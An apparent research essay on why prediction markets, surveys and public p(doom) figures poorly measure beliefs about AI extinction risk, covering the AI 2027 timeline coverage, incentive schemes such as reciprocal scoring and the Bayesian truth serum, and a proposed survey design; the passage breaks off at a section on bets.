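Nobody who buys Yes in a market on human extinction can collect if they are right. A reader replying to Kendiukhov, in *AI doom markets*, called such markets "mana-weighted polls". The creator of one Manifold extinction market wrote that the incentives that usually make markets accurate "turn into a negative" on this subject.

Some markets can't even pay anyone for being right. One example is Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*, where nine traders put Anthropic at 55% and OpenAI at 48%. They may sincerely believe those numbers, but they have no financial reason to report them honestly.

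A 2024 copy of Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* listed two nearly identical extinction markets among its related questions. "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2030?" stood at 7%, and "Will AI wipe out humanity by 2030? [resolves N/A in 2027]" stood at 12%. When a Manifold market resolves N/A, the platform cancels the trades and returns everyone's mana.

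Take shares that pay 100 mana, and let r be a trader's probability of extinction. In an ordinary market, someone who buys Yes at 7 gains 93 with probability r and loses 7 otherwise, so her expected gain is

93r − 7(1 − r) = 100r − 7.

A trader who buys Yes at 7 mana breaks even on average when r, the probability she gives the event, is 7%, which is why people read prices as probabilities. In the first extinction market, she can't collect the 93 mana profit if she is right, so her expected return is −7(1 − r), a loss for any r below 100%. Someone who buys No can expect to gain 7(1 − r). Even a person who is 90% sure of extinction would expect to make 0.7 mana by betting against it.

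| Market | Yes buyer, if humanity survives | No buyer, if humanity survives | Either buyer, if AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, Yes at 7 mana | Loses 7 | Gains 7 | Nothing to collect |
| N/A in 2027, Yes at 12 mana | Gets 12 back | Gets 88 back | Nothing to collect |

If traders cared only about mana, they would buy No in the first market until the price of Yes reached zero. One reason they don't is the long wait for the payout. A No share bought for 93 mana in mid-2024 pays 100 in 2030, a return of about 1.3% a year. *scrooge mcduck's shortform* points out that traders can earn more elsewhere. Someone who could make 5% a year on other markets would have no reason to correct this one until Yes rose above about 23%. Manifold has at times lent users mana interest-free, which makes the wait less of a deterrent. Some Yes buyers may also hope to sell at a higher price before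 the deadline, whether or not they believe in extinction.

So the 7% shows that some people were willing to buy Yes and that others didn't find it worthwhile to push the price down further, but it doesn't measure anybody's estimate of the probability.

In the second market, both sides get their mana back if humanity survives, so their expected profit is zero at any price. They give up only the use of their mana until 2027. We would expect the higher price if some Yes buyers were expressing alarm, since they could do so there without losing mana. But an honest pessimist might also prefer the second market, because betting on her real view in the first would cost her mana. The 12% could therefore be either more expressive or more sincere than the 7%. The two markets may also have attracted different traders, and we can't tell from a single day's prices which explanation is right. Randomly assigning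 people from the same group to one set of terms or the other would at least remove the differences between traders.

Other prices show that these markets track probability only loosely. The creator of the Manifold market on extinction from any cause noticed that its price was lower than that of the market on extinction caused by AI, although extinction from any cause includes extinction caused by AI. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* was priced at 5% in an undated copy, below the 7% for AI killing everybody. It had seven traders, and one commenter took it to cover only disasters that left Manifold able to settle the bet.

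More traders don't solve the problem, since they all face the same payoffs. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, in a copy from June 2026, shows 14% for AI wiping out humanity before 2100, with 814 traders. The median forecast from AI experts in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity was 3%. The difference could reflect Manifold's users, the four years between the two figures or a wish to sound the alarm. Dismissive traders are even harder to identify, because someone who buys No to mock the idea of AI risk makes the same trade as someone who wants the mana.

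Metaculus has a similar flaw. Forecasters can only receive a score on an extinction question if it resolves "no", so the best answer for their score is 0.1% whatever they believe. The community's forecasts are higher than that, presumably because few people care about points they would receive in 2100. But the forecasts are also inconsistent with each other. The creator of the Manifold market multiplied several Metaculus forecasts and got a 3.6% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2030, while Metaculus' forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1.4%. He treated the steps as independent and warned against taking his result seriously. Careless answers to separate questions could also produce this mismatch, even if nobody was forecasting expressively.

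### Election markets and how fast prices recover

Elections are the best-studied case of people betting on an outcome they want. Rasooly and Rozzi recount that politicians have often bet on themselves to improve their published odds, and cite an attempt to manipulate prices before Berlin's 1999 state election. These bets are a form of advocacy, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary voters, who might bet on their own candidate for pleasure, from optimism or because they have good information.

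A market can still be accurate if other traders correct such bets. Astral Codex Ten mentions a skilled trader who moved Manifold's election price closer to the forecast from FiveThirtyEight, a polling analysis site. An informal survey found that Manifold's users lean Democratic, yet Manifold beat several traditional prediction markets on the 2022 US midterm elections. However, Democrats did better that year than many people expected, so a bias toward them, rather than skill, could explain the result.

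It is hard to tell from past elections how well other traders correct partisan bets, because nobody knows what the price would have been without those bets. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this with an experiment on 817 Manifold markets, many of them on elections or AI. They bet at random to push the price up five percentage points in some markets and down five in others, and left the rest alone. The gap between the raised and lowered groups shrank from 10 points to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60, so other traders had undone less than half of the push in two months. In a smaller follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars, prices again recovered only partly within a week.

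In the researchers' model, a push can last because some traders treat the new price as evidence and move their own estimates toward it instead of betting against it. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. They also seemed to recover faster when Metaculus had a forecast for the same question, with 47% of the push gone after a week compared with 23% in markets without one, though that difference could be due to chance.

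Rasooly and Rozzi's main experiment used only markets due to resolve by the end of 2025. They left out longer ones as less typical of other platforms, but they note that very long markets may be relatively easy to manipulate. Most questions about AGI or extinction run that long, and traders rarely have evidence as good as an election poll for correcting the price. A few expressive traders could therefore hold such a price up or down for months. If their trades persuade others, later traders may sincerely believe a probability that was first set to express an attitude.

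## Reading an AI risk figure or date that someone announces in public

Surveys and forecasting platforms usually publish the question behind each number. When someone gives a p(doom) in an interview or puts a year in the title of a report, readers often have to work out the question for themselves. It helps to ask:

- Which event is the speaker forecasting, and by when?
- Does the forecast assume anything, such as governments doing nothing?
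- Is a date the speaker's median or the single most likely year?
- Who was the audience?
- Has the speaker given a different figure elsewhere?
- What does the speaker gain if people believe it?

A risk figure can depend on assumptions that are easy to miss. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 40% chance of killing everyone if companies keep racing and a 1% chance if governments slow them down, and she is 90% sure that governments will. Her honest overall figure is 4.9%. A minister who hears "about 5%" may decide that nobody needs to slow down, although the figure is low only because she expects a slowdown.

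An announced date can also be ambiguous because it may be the forecaster's most likely year or her median. Suppose she gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% over later decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is the end of 2029, and she thinks there is a 77% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of 2027. Forecasts often have a long tail of later dates like this, because AGI could arrive decades from now but can't arrive in the past. The most likely year therefore tends to be earlier than the median and sound more urgent, even when the forecaster reports both honestly.

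### The year in the title of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI far surpasses humans at every kind of mental work by the end of 2027. In one ending, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down and keeps its AI under control. The authors wrote that they aimed for predictive accuracy and were not recommending the scenario.

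When drafting of *AI 2027* began in early 2024, its lead author, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median AGI date of 2027. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The team considered moving the story back a year, but decided that this would take too long and wouldn't change its implications. They explained in the first footnote that their medians were somewhat later than the scenario's AGI date, which was roughly the year they considered most likely.

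Many readers never reached the footnote. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, complained that the title would attract attention in the short term but damage credibility once 2027 came. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP, which was about the scenario, Lifland accepted that the name was one reason people focused on timelines more than the team had expected. He said some readers were annoyed that 2027 wasn't the authors' median, but he thought many others had rightly concluded that AGI could come soon. Kokotajlo told Yudkowsky that the team would probably have changed the title if he had objected before the launch. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the opening page saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive.

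The authors disclosed the difference, and Kokotajlo had publicly announced his move to 2028 two months before the launch, so this wasn't misreporting. But they could honestly have chosen any of several dates, and they put the most urgent one in the title. They may have done so to get attention or to avoid rewriting the story.

### How newspapers reported the later updates

By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc wrote that an expert who had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline.

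AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, objected that several news outlets had implied its authors were confident about 2027. Some had also compared the old most likely year with a new median, and had attributed to Kokotajlo a date based on Lifland's settings in the group's forecasting model. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half, but comparing the 2027 in the title with Lifland's new median gives a delay of eight years. The group admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

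Inc had also changed the event being forecast. The scenario has superhuman AI arriving in 2027, but the killing comes in 2030 and in only one of the two endings. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance that an AI with goals of its own would kill all humans at less than 50%.

The forecasts then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The forecast was mainly based on an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically.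 Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The November post is a good test for the questions above. Its subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", is firmer than the forecasts in the text. The authors gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown but urged the industry to pause, so they were plainly hoping to influence policy.

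Kokotajlo's other statements that month need the same care. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo put the chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and also writes that he expects superintelligence in 2027. Superintelligence is harder to reach than AI that beats top experts, and no forecast in the November post put the chance of even the latter above 65% by then. "Expects" can therefore mean only slightly more likely than not, unless Kokotajlo changed his mind within two weeks or Patel was simplifying.

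The authors' record counts against the idea that they choose dates to cause alarm. They moved their medians later during 2025, which made them easy to criticize. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. People who only wanted to frighten the public would have had little reason to publish that. The authors could still be too quick to believe evidence that supports the scenario they are known for, but that would be congenial inference rather than misreporting.

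### Hiding a high estimate to seem reasonable

People who worry about AI can also have reasons to sound less worried than they are. In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, accused much of the AI safety community of this. They wrote that many of its members privately thought all progress toward AGI should already have stopped, and that continuing had more than a 10% chance of killing everyone, but publicly supported responsible scaling policies, under which companies keep building stronger models but promise to add safeguards along the way. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably misleads people, whatever the motive. They criticized Paul Christiano in particular for his silence.

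Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He said he often pointed out building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. Others replied that Leahy and Alfour had misjudged what people believed, since many of those they criticized thought regulation short of a pause could bring the risk below 10%. Someone who declines to call for a pause isn't necessarily hiding their estimate of the risk, since they can believe the danger is serious and still think a general pause is bad policy.

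It also matters whether people leave out a number or give a false one. A critic who interviewed people working on AI policy found that many of them were more worried about AI taking over but talked mostly about AI-designed bioweapons, because officials found that danger easier to accept. They sincerely believed in the bioweapons risk, so their argument was selective but not false. They would be misreporting if someone asked them directly about a takeover and they gave a lower probability than they believed.

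Even when asked directly, people may not give a number. At a 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, president of the research organization RAND, how much risk AGI posed. Matheny said he didn't know, and described measures that would be useful whether AGI was near or far. One critic thought this answer gave a false impression of his views, while another thought it was a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. The second critic has the better case, because without a private estimate from Matheny there is nothing to compare his answer with.

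Christiano has since become much more outspoken. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he called for a pause and said that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so this doesn't show that he was hiding such a belief then.

In 2025 Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argued that understatement doesn't persuade people. He described a dinner where he had encouraged the other guests to speak frankly to an elected official. The boldest claim they made was that AI might help Iran build nuclear weapons. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that the process could start in as little as three years.

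Soares also thinks that mild demands make a serious warning less believable. He advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, to be more explicit about extinction. In his view, people who really expected everyone to die wouldn't ask companies for annual safety reports. One of the drafters instead concluded from the veto that a weaker bill might have passed.

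Soares's best evidence is the early praise for his book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, and five endorsed it strongly. But few of the celebrities they cold-emailed replied, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private wouldn't do so in public. Soares was asking people to say plainly what they believed, not to give higher numbers, but in a community that admires boldness, someone who believes the risk is 5% may be tempted to say 25%.

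### What company leaders gain

Critics accuse the heads of AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful, or to get governments to focus on distant threats instead of present harms. Other critics accuse them of playing the danger down to reassure investors and avoid regulation. The two accusations make different predictions:

| What to check | If leaders exaggerate for publicity | If leaders play the danger down |
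|---|---|---|
| What they say in private | They are calmer than in public | They are more worried than in public |
| Who warns the most | Those who profit most from excitement about AI | Those with the least to lose from regulation |
| What happens as a company grows | Warnings continue for as long as they help it | Warnings fade as investors and regulators take notice |

The publicity theory doesn't explain well which executives warn the most. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the leaders of Google DeepMind have all said that AI could cause human extinction. But most heads of the largest technology companies, which also profited from the AI boom, have been dismissive. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told WIRED in 2023 that he wasn't at all worried about AGI arriving, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. Publicity might still have mattered more to a young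 company seeking money and staff than to Microsoft.

Altman's statements over time fit both accusations. In February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, he wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and the only downside he specified in a 2024 essay was disruption to jobs. He may have exaggerated the danger when he needed supporters, played it down once regulation became a threat, or honestly changed his mind. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 doesn't settle the question, because a company that had exaggerated a distant danger to avoid present rules might also have opposed the bill.

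Private remarks would be better evidence, but few become public. An anonymous employee of a leading AI company told a journalist about discussing the subject in very private settings with nearly everyone relevant, and said that these people's concern was usually genuine. This counts against the publicity theory, but it is only one account from someone who works in the industry.

A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. Todd scored recent AI forecasts and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic about the pace of progress.

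### p(doom) as a badge and as a guide to policy

A p(doom) can be useful even if, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, giving a high one has become a way to signal commitment to AI safety. Liron Shapira, who hosts the interview show *Doom Debates*, says a guest's p(doom) often explains which policies they support. His main example is a debate about banning superintelligence between the physicist Max Tegmark, who gave a p(doom) above 90%, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who gave one below 0.1%. Shapira thought these numbers made their disagreement over policy much clearer.

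Shapira mainly uses the number to tell whether someone's p(doom) is between 10 and 90% or close to one of the extremes, so the difference between 30 and 40% hardly matters to him. That is sensible, but it doesn't show that the answers are sincere. If two speakers chose their numbers purely to show which side they were on, those numbers would predict their policy views just as well. There is no sign that Tegmark or Ball did this, but the fit between a person's p(doom) and policy views isn't evidence about the risk itself.

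A low p(doom) can also be a poor guide to policy. Some people give a low number because they assume humanity will see the danger and slow down, so they may support the same measures as someone who says 50%. Others give a figure near zero because they take "doom" to mean complete extinction, even though they think AI is likely to kill all but a few thousand people.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record of forecasting other events doesn't show that someone can estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never reports less than 1%. If the two forecast different events, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which one was better. If they forecast the same events, it would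 still take about 80,000 questions by my rough calculation. Someone who says 1% when the true risk is one in a million can therefore have an excellent record.

That is a strong objection to using general forecasting skill to choose between very small probabilities of extinction. It matters less for timelines, since forecasts about next year's AI models can be checked. It shows only that a good record elsewhere can't tell us whether a figure of 1% is too high.

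### Describing AI risk without a single probability

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability hides how much a speaker doesn't know. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might estimate the probability of rolling a star as 1/3, based on the sides you have seen. But it could be as low as 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief, because you know of only one star, or as high as 4/6, which he calls the Plausibility, because only two sides are definitely blank.

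For AI risk, he suggests replacing the single number with three that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. He converts them to a probability with the formula

p = C / (C + N).

An expert who says 25% could mean C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance. She could also mean C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, which gives the same probability but means she knows almost nothing either way. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

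Lohn applies this to the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, whose initial medians were 25% and about 0.1%. In principle, both groups could have had the same Belief of 0.0005 and disagreed only about how strong the evidence against catastrophe was. We can't tell whether they did, because nobody asked them. He proposes continuing to ask experts for a probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it.

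The extra answers can greatly change a combined forecast. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they attribute the rest to ignorance, Lohn's method gives a combined Belief of 32%. If instead the first is 85% certain there will be no catastrophe and the second is 80% certain, one standard rule gives 4.2%.

The method has its own problems. An expert with C = 0.001, N = 0 and I = 0.999 has almost no evidence, but the formula gives a probability of 100%. Lohn acknowledges that the rules for combining experts' answers can also give paradoxical results, and that analysts have had much more practice at estimating probabilities. His two extra questions are useful even without the formulas. An advocate can exaggerate the strength of the evidence as easily as a probability, but if she has to describe the evidence, others can start checking it before 2100.

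## Eliciting honest forecasts when the outcome is decades away or leaves no one to pay

Suppose researchers promise each survey respondent up to $100 in 2100, depending on the Brier score of her forecast of human extinction by then. If she believes the probability is 5% but reports 15%, her expected payment falls by $1. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $1 in 2100 is worth about 3 cents today, so exaggerating costs her almost nothing.

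A paid forecaster couldn't collect her money after an extinction, so she has the same reason as forecasters on Metaculus to report the lowest probability she can. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares this to asking an adviser for the risk that a firm will go bankrupt this quarter and paying her when the quarter ends. The adviser should say zero whatever she thinks, because she gets paid only if the firm survives.

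Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check. He doesn't yet recommend using any of them in science, policy or business, because there are few good experiments and respondents often can't follow the rules. He also notes that the theory assumes respondents don't care what the organizer does with their answers. Advocates do care, so they will still exaggerate if moving the published number is worth more to them than the payment.

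### Predicting what another group will say

In reciprocal scoring, the organizer divides skilled forecasters into two separate groups and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. The organizer can pay as soon as both groups have submitted their forecasts. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) argues for using the method on existential risks, where feedback on accuracy comes too slowly to help.

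Suppose the payment is $20 minus 10 cents for every squared percentage point between a person's answer and the other group's median, which is 4%. Someone who writes 5% earns $19.90 and someone who writes 15% earns $7.90, so the exaggeration that cost 3 cents before now costs $12.

However, writing 4% pays slightly more than writing 5%, even for someone who believes 5%. In the model that Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give in *Reciprocal Scoring*, a forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about the prize, with weight π. Her best answer is

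(α × own estimate + π × expected answer of the others) / (α + π).

If a forecaster believes 5%, expects the others to say 1% and cares four times as much about the prize as about being right, she will answer 1.8%. Karger and colleagues argue that a forecaster's own estimate and her prediction of the others' estimates should usually coincide, because careful researchers will expect other careful people to reach the same answer. That is plausible for the price of oil, but on AI risk people know that the other camp disagrees with them, so a sincere dissenter loses money by saying what she thinks.

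In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. Some could win $100 for accuracy, some could win it for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the rest could win it only by lottery. The typical person paid to match the superforecasters was as accurate as the typical person paid for accuracy, and both did better than the lottery group. Payment for accuracy worked slightly better on a second measure that used each person's whole range of estimates.

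Lehmann objects that the participants were predicting superforecasters' answers, not each other's, and may have trusted the superforecasters to be nearly right. The experiment also doesn't show that reciprocal scoring restrains advocates, because nobody had a political reason to exaggerate the temperature in New York.

In a second study in summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. Each person's bonus depended on matching the other team. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was too low, at about 280,000 compared with an actual number just under 379,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported exactly what they believed.

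A camp that has a majority in both groups can defeat the method. If six out of ten people in each group write 20%, both medians are 20% and those people collect the full $20, while an honest member who writes 5% gets nothing. Karger and colleagues suggest hiding who is in which group, using more than two groups and monitoring how people reason. An organizer could also reward people for matching a group of superforecasters. But the superforecasters' median for extinction was 0.38% in the 2022 tournament, so worried experts might write low numbers for the money without changing their minds.

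Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a prediction market in which people forecast one after another. After each forecast the market may close at random, and the organizer pays most participants according to how close they were to the final forecast. The last forecaster has the most information, so the organizer can use her forecast in place of the true outcome, unless she is an advocate.

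### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

Matching schemes punish people who hold unusual views. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoids this by rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Each person chooses an answer and also predicts how many others will choose it. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share / predicted share),

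where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Respondents also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose a survey asks AI researchers whether the risk of extinction is at least 5%. Everyone knows that the share who believe this is either 60% or 20%, and at first considers the two equally likely. A researcher who believes it herself should now put the chance of the 60% case at 75%, because she is more likely to hold the view if it is common. A researcher who doesn't believe it should put that chance at only 33%. In a large survey where everyone else is honest, their expected scores are:

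| What the researcher believes | Answers "at least 5%" | Answers "below 5%" |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is at least 5% | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| The risk is below 5% | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both do best by telling the truth, even if they think they are in the minority.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items were made up, and people paid by the truth serum claimed to recognize fewer of those. This is good evidence that the payment can reduce one kind of false answer, but the people in this study had no cause to promote by answering falsely, as someone forecasting AI risk might.

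An organized camp could gain by lying. Suppose only 20% of the researchers believe the risk is at least 5%, but half of the others agree to say they do. The share giving that answer rises to 60%. If everyone's predictions of that share stay the same, averaging about 36%, the liars score 0.51 and the people who honestly answer "below 5%" score −0.45. A camp that wanted to make AI look safe could do the same in reverse.

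The formula is also hard to explain, and respondents who don't understand it have to take the organizer's word that answering honestly is in their interest. *Surprising Popularity* describes a related method that treats the surprisingly common answer as the one most likely to be true. Using this method here would be risky, because an unexpectedly large number of worried researchers might only show that many had kept their worries to themselves.

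### Short-run questions tied to the distant one

An organizer can avoid these schemes by paying for forecasts of nearer events that affect the long-term risk. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

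To connect a nearer event to extinction, the organizer asks for the probability of the event (s), the probability of extinction if it happens (d₁) and the probability of extinction if it doesn't (d₀). These imply an overall risk of

s × d₁ + (1 − s) × d₀.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI passes some difficult test by the end of 2028. She thinks the risk of extinction is 8% if it passes and 2% if it doesn't, so her overall figure is 5%. If she wants to publish 15%, the Brier score gives her a reason to keep the 50% unchanged, but she can triple the other two numbers to 24% and 6%, which nobody can score before 2100. Still, if AI fails the test, she will have to lower her public estimate from 15% to 6% or explain why she hasn't.

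She could avoid this by writing 15% for both cases, which would mean passing the test has no bearing on the risk. That would be hard to defend if she also cites AI progress as a reason for alarm. Someone who writes 0.1% for both cases has the same problem if he cites slow progress as a reason for calm.

Researchers can pay the panel for accurate forecasts of AI progress, but not for accurate forecasts of catastrophe, the risk of which the Forecasting Research Institute reported as 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Payment therefore leaves out much of what the camps disagree about, as the weak cruxes in the adversarial collaboration suggest.

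Conditional questions about policies need extra care because forecasters may infer why a policy was adopted. Karger and colleagues explain that a forecaster might expect more deaths in a world with a mask mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying. Similarly, someone might give a higher risk of catastrophe if governments pause AI, because she thinks they would pause only after a serious scare. The organizer should ask her to assume that the pause starts immediately and that everything else stays the same.

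Prizes can also distort short-run forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that large prizes for the top performers can encourage extreme forecasts, since moderate ones rarely win. Paying everyone a little for each improvement in their score is safer.

### Questions that a panel settles later

No official source will announce that AGI exists, so the institute's AGI question depends on whether most panelists agree that it does. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the panel report, defended this approach in an online discussion, arguing that it lets the institute pay for accuracy on questions that would otherwise be matters of opinion.

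A forecast of what a panel will say differs from a forecast of what will happen. In summer 2025 the institute asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid", which the report published that November described as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

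Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a share of the vote isn't a probability. Someone who predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. By early December the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

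The difference can be large. The institute scores these answers by squared error, so a forecaster does best by giving the average share she expects. Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. Her best answer is

0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15% = 22.5%,

more than twice the probability she gives to rapid progress. The two numbers would match only if she expected every panelist to judge correctly. Some respondents may also have answered the simpler question by mistake, so even the corrected figure is hard to interpret.

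Forecasters answer the AGI question with a probability, which avoids the confusion between shares and chances, but they can still vote on the outcome. Suppose 138 of 300 panelists, or 46%, vote yes because they think AGI exists. If 15 others vote yes because they want governments to act, the total reaches 51% and the question resolves as if AGI exists. Anyone among the 15 who had forecast an early date also gets a better score. Panelists who want to play AI down could likewise withhold yes votes.

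People leaving the panel can also change the result. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds. By 2050, the voters may have little in common with the people who made the forecasts.

The simplest solution is to have people who made no forecasts judge the claims. In *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, forecasters predicted what one researcher would conclude about various claims, and the researcher then evaluated a random sample of those claims. The organizer can preserve the incentive by paying more for each checked forecast, ten times as much if the researcher checks one claim in ten. An advocate would then have to influence the researcher, so the organizer should choose someone both camps accept and keep the name secret until the forecasts are in.

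### Anonymity, honesty requests and a box for policy views

An organizer can keep respondents' names private, or never collect them, so that respondents can't use their forecasts to signal to others. Without names, though, the organizer can't score people's short-run forecasts or see how their views change. A good compromise is for an outside firm to keep the names and give the organizer only a code for each person. The organizer should also paraphrase written explanations, because people in a small field may recognize each other's arguments.

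Anonymity may not reduce exaggeration, though. In the earlier model of shading, expression and advocacy each added five points to the answer of a forecaster who believed 5%, so she wrote 15%. If anonymity removes the expressive motive, she writes 10%. But if it also halves the weight she puts on accuracy, because nobody can embarrass her later, advocacy adds ten points instead of five and she writes 15% again. An organizer could test this by telling a random half of the respondents that their names will appear beside their answers, although some of that half would probably drop out.

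Requests for honesty have small effects in political surveys, but they take only one sentence, so there is little reason to leave them out. The request can be specific, for example by asking for the probability the respondent would use for a private decision about her own life.

A separate box for policy views on the survey form lets respondents say that governments should pause AI, or leave it alone, without distorting their probability to make the point. The box should come before the probability question, and the organizer should promise to publish both results together. An advocate may still exaggerate if she thinks journalists will quote only the probability.

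Testing whether the box works takes a large sample. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an organizer needs about 4,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect. Most expert panels are far smaller, so giving everyone the box makes more sense than withholding it from half the panel.

### An order of steps for an AI risk survey

The costs below are for 100 experts, based on the rates in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* of about $167 per survey for an expert and $83 for a superforecaster. The prizes are suggestions.

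| Step | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| 1. Write the question with a clear event, deadline and conditions. Ask ten experts to explain it in their own words. | $1,700 and a week or two |
| 2. Record the background of everyone invited, so that the sample can be compared with the people who didn't reply. | Several days of staff time |
| 3. Give respondents codes, promise to publish only group results and ask for honesty. | A small fee for the firm that keeps the names |
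| 4. Ask for policy views, then for each person's own probability. Don't tie payment to either answer. | $17,000 for the experts' time, including the remaining steps |
| 5. Ask five short-run questions and link them to the long-run risk. Pay up to $10 per question by Brier score. | Up to $5,000 and a wait of a year or two |
| 6. Ask respondents to predict the median of 20 superforecasters, and pay up to $20 for being close. | Up to $3,700, including the superforecasters' time |
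| 7. Ask anonymously whether respondents reported their real beliefs. | About a minute each |

Comparing the people invited with those who replied is worthwhile. The institute found that 28% of its expert respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those it invited, although adjusting for this difference barely changed the results.

The organizer should ask for the respondent's own probability before her prediction of the superforecasters' median, so that thinking about their answers doesn't influence hers, and should publish the two separately. If an expert gives 20% as her own probability and predicts 1% for the superforecasters, she knows that they disagree with her, and the payment gave her no reason to hide it. If money is short, the organizer should cut the median prediction first, because only the short-run questions compare her answers with what happens.

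## Designing a bet on AI catastrophe and working out what it reveals

Survey organizers can't pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction, but two people who disagree about the risk can make a bet that pays the pessimist in advance. Several people have made such bets about AI. The terms of a bet imply a probability, but neither person necessarily believes it.

### The case for betting

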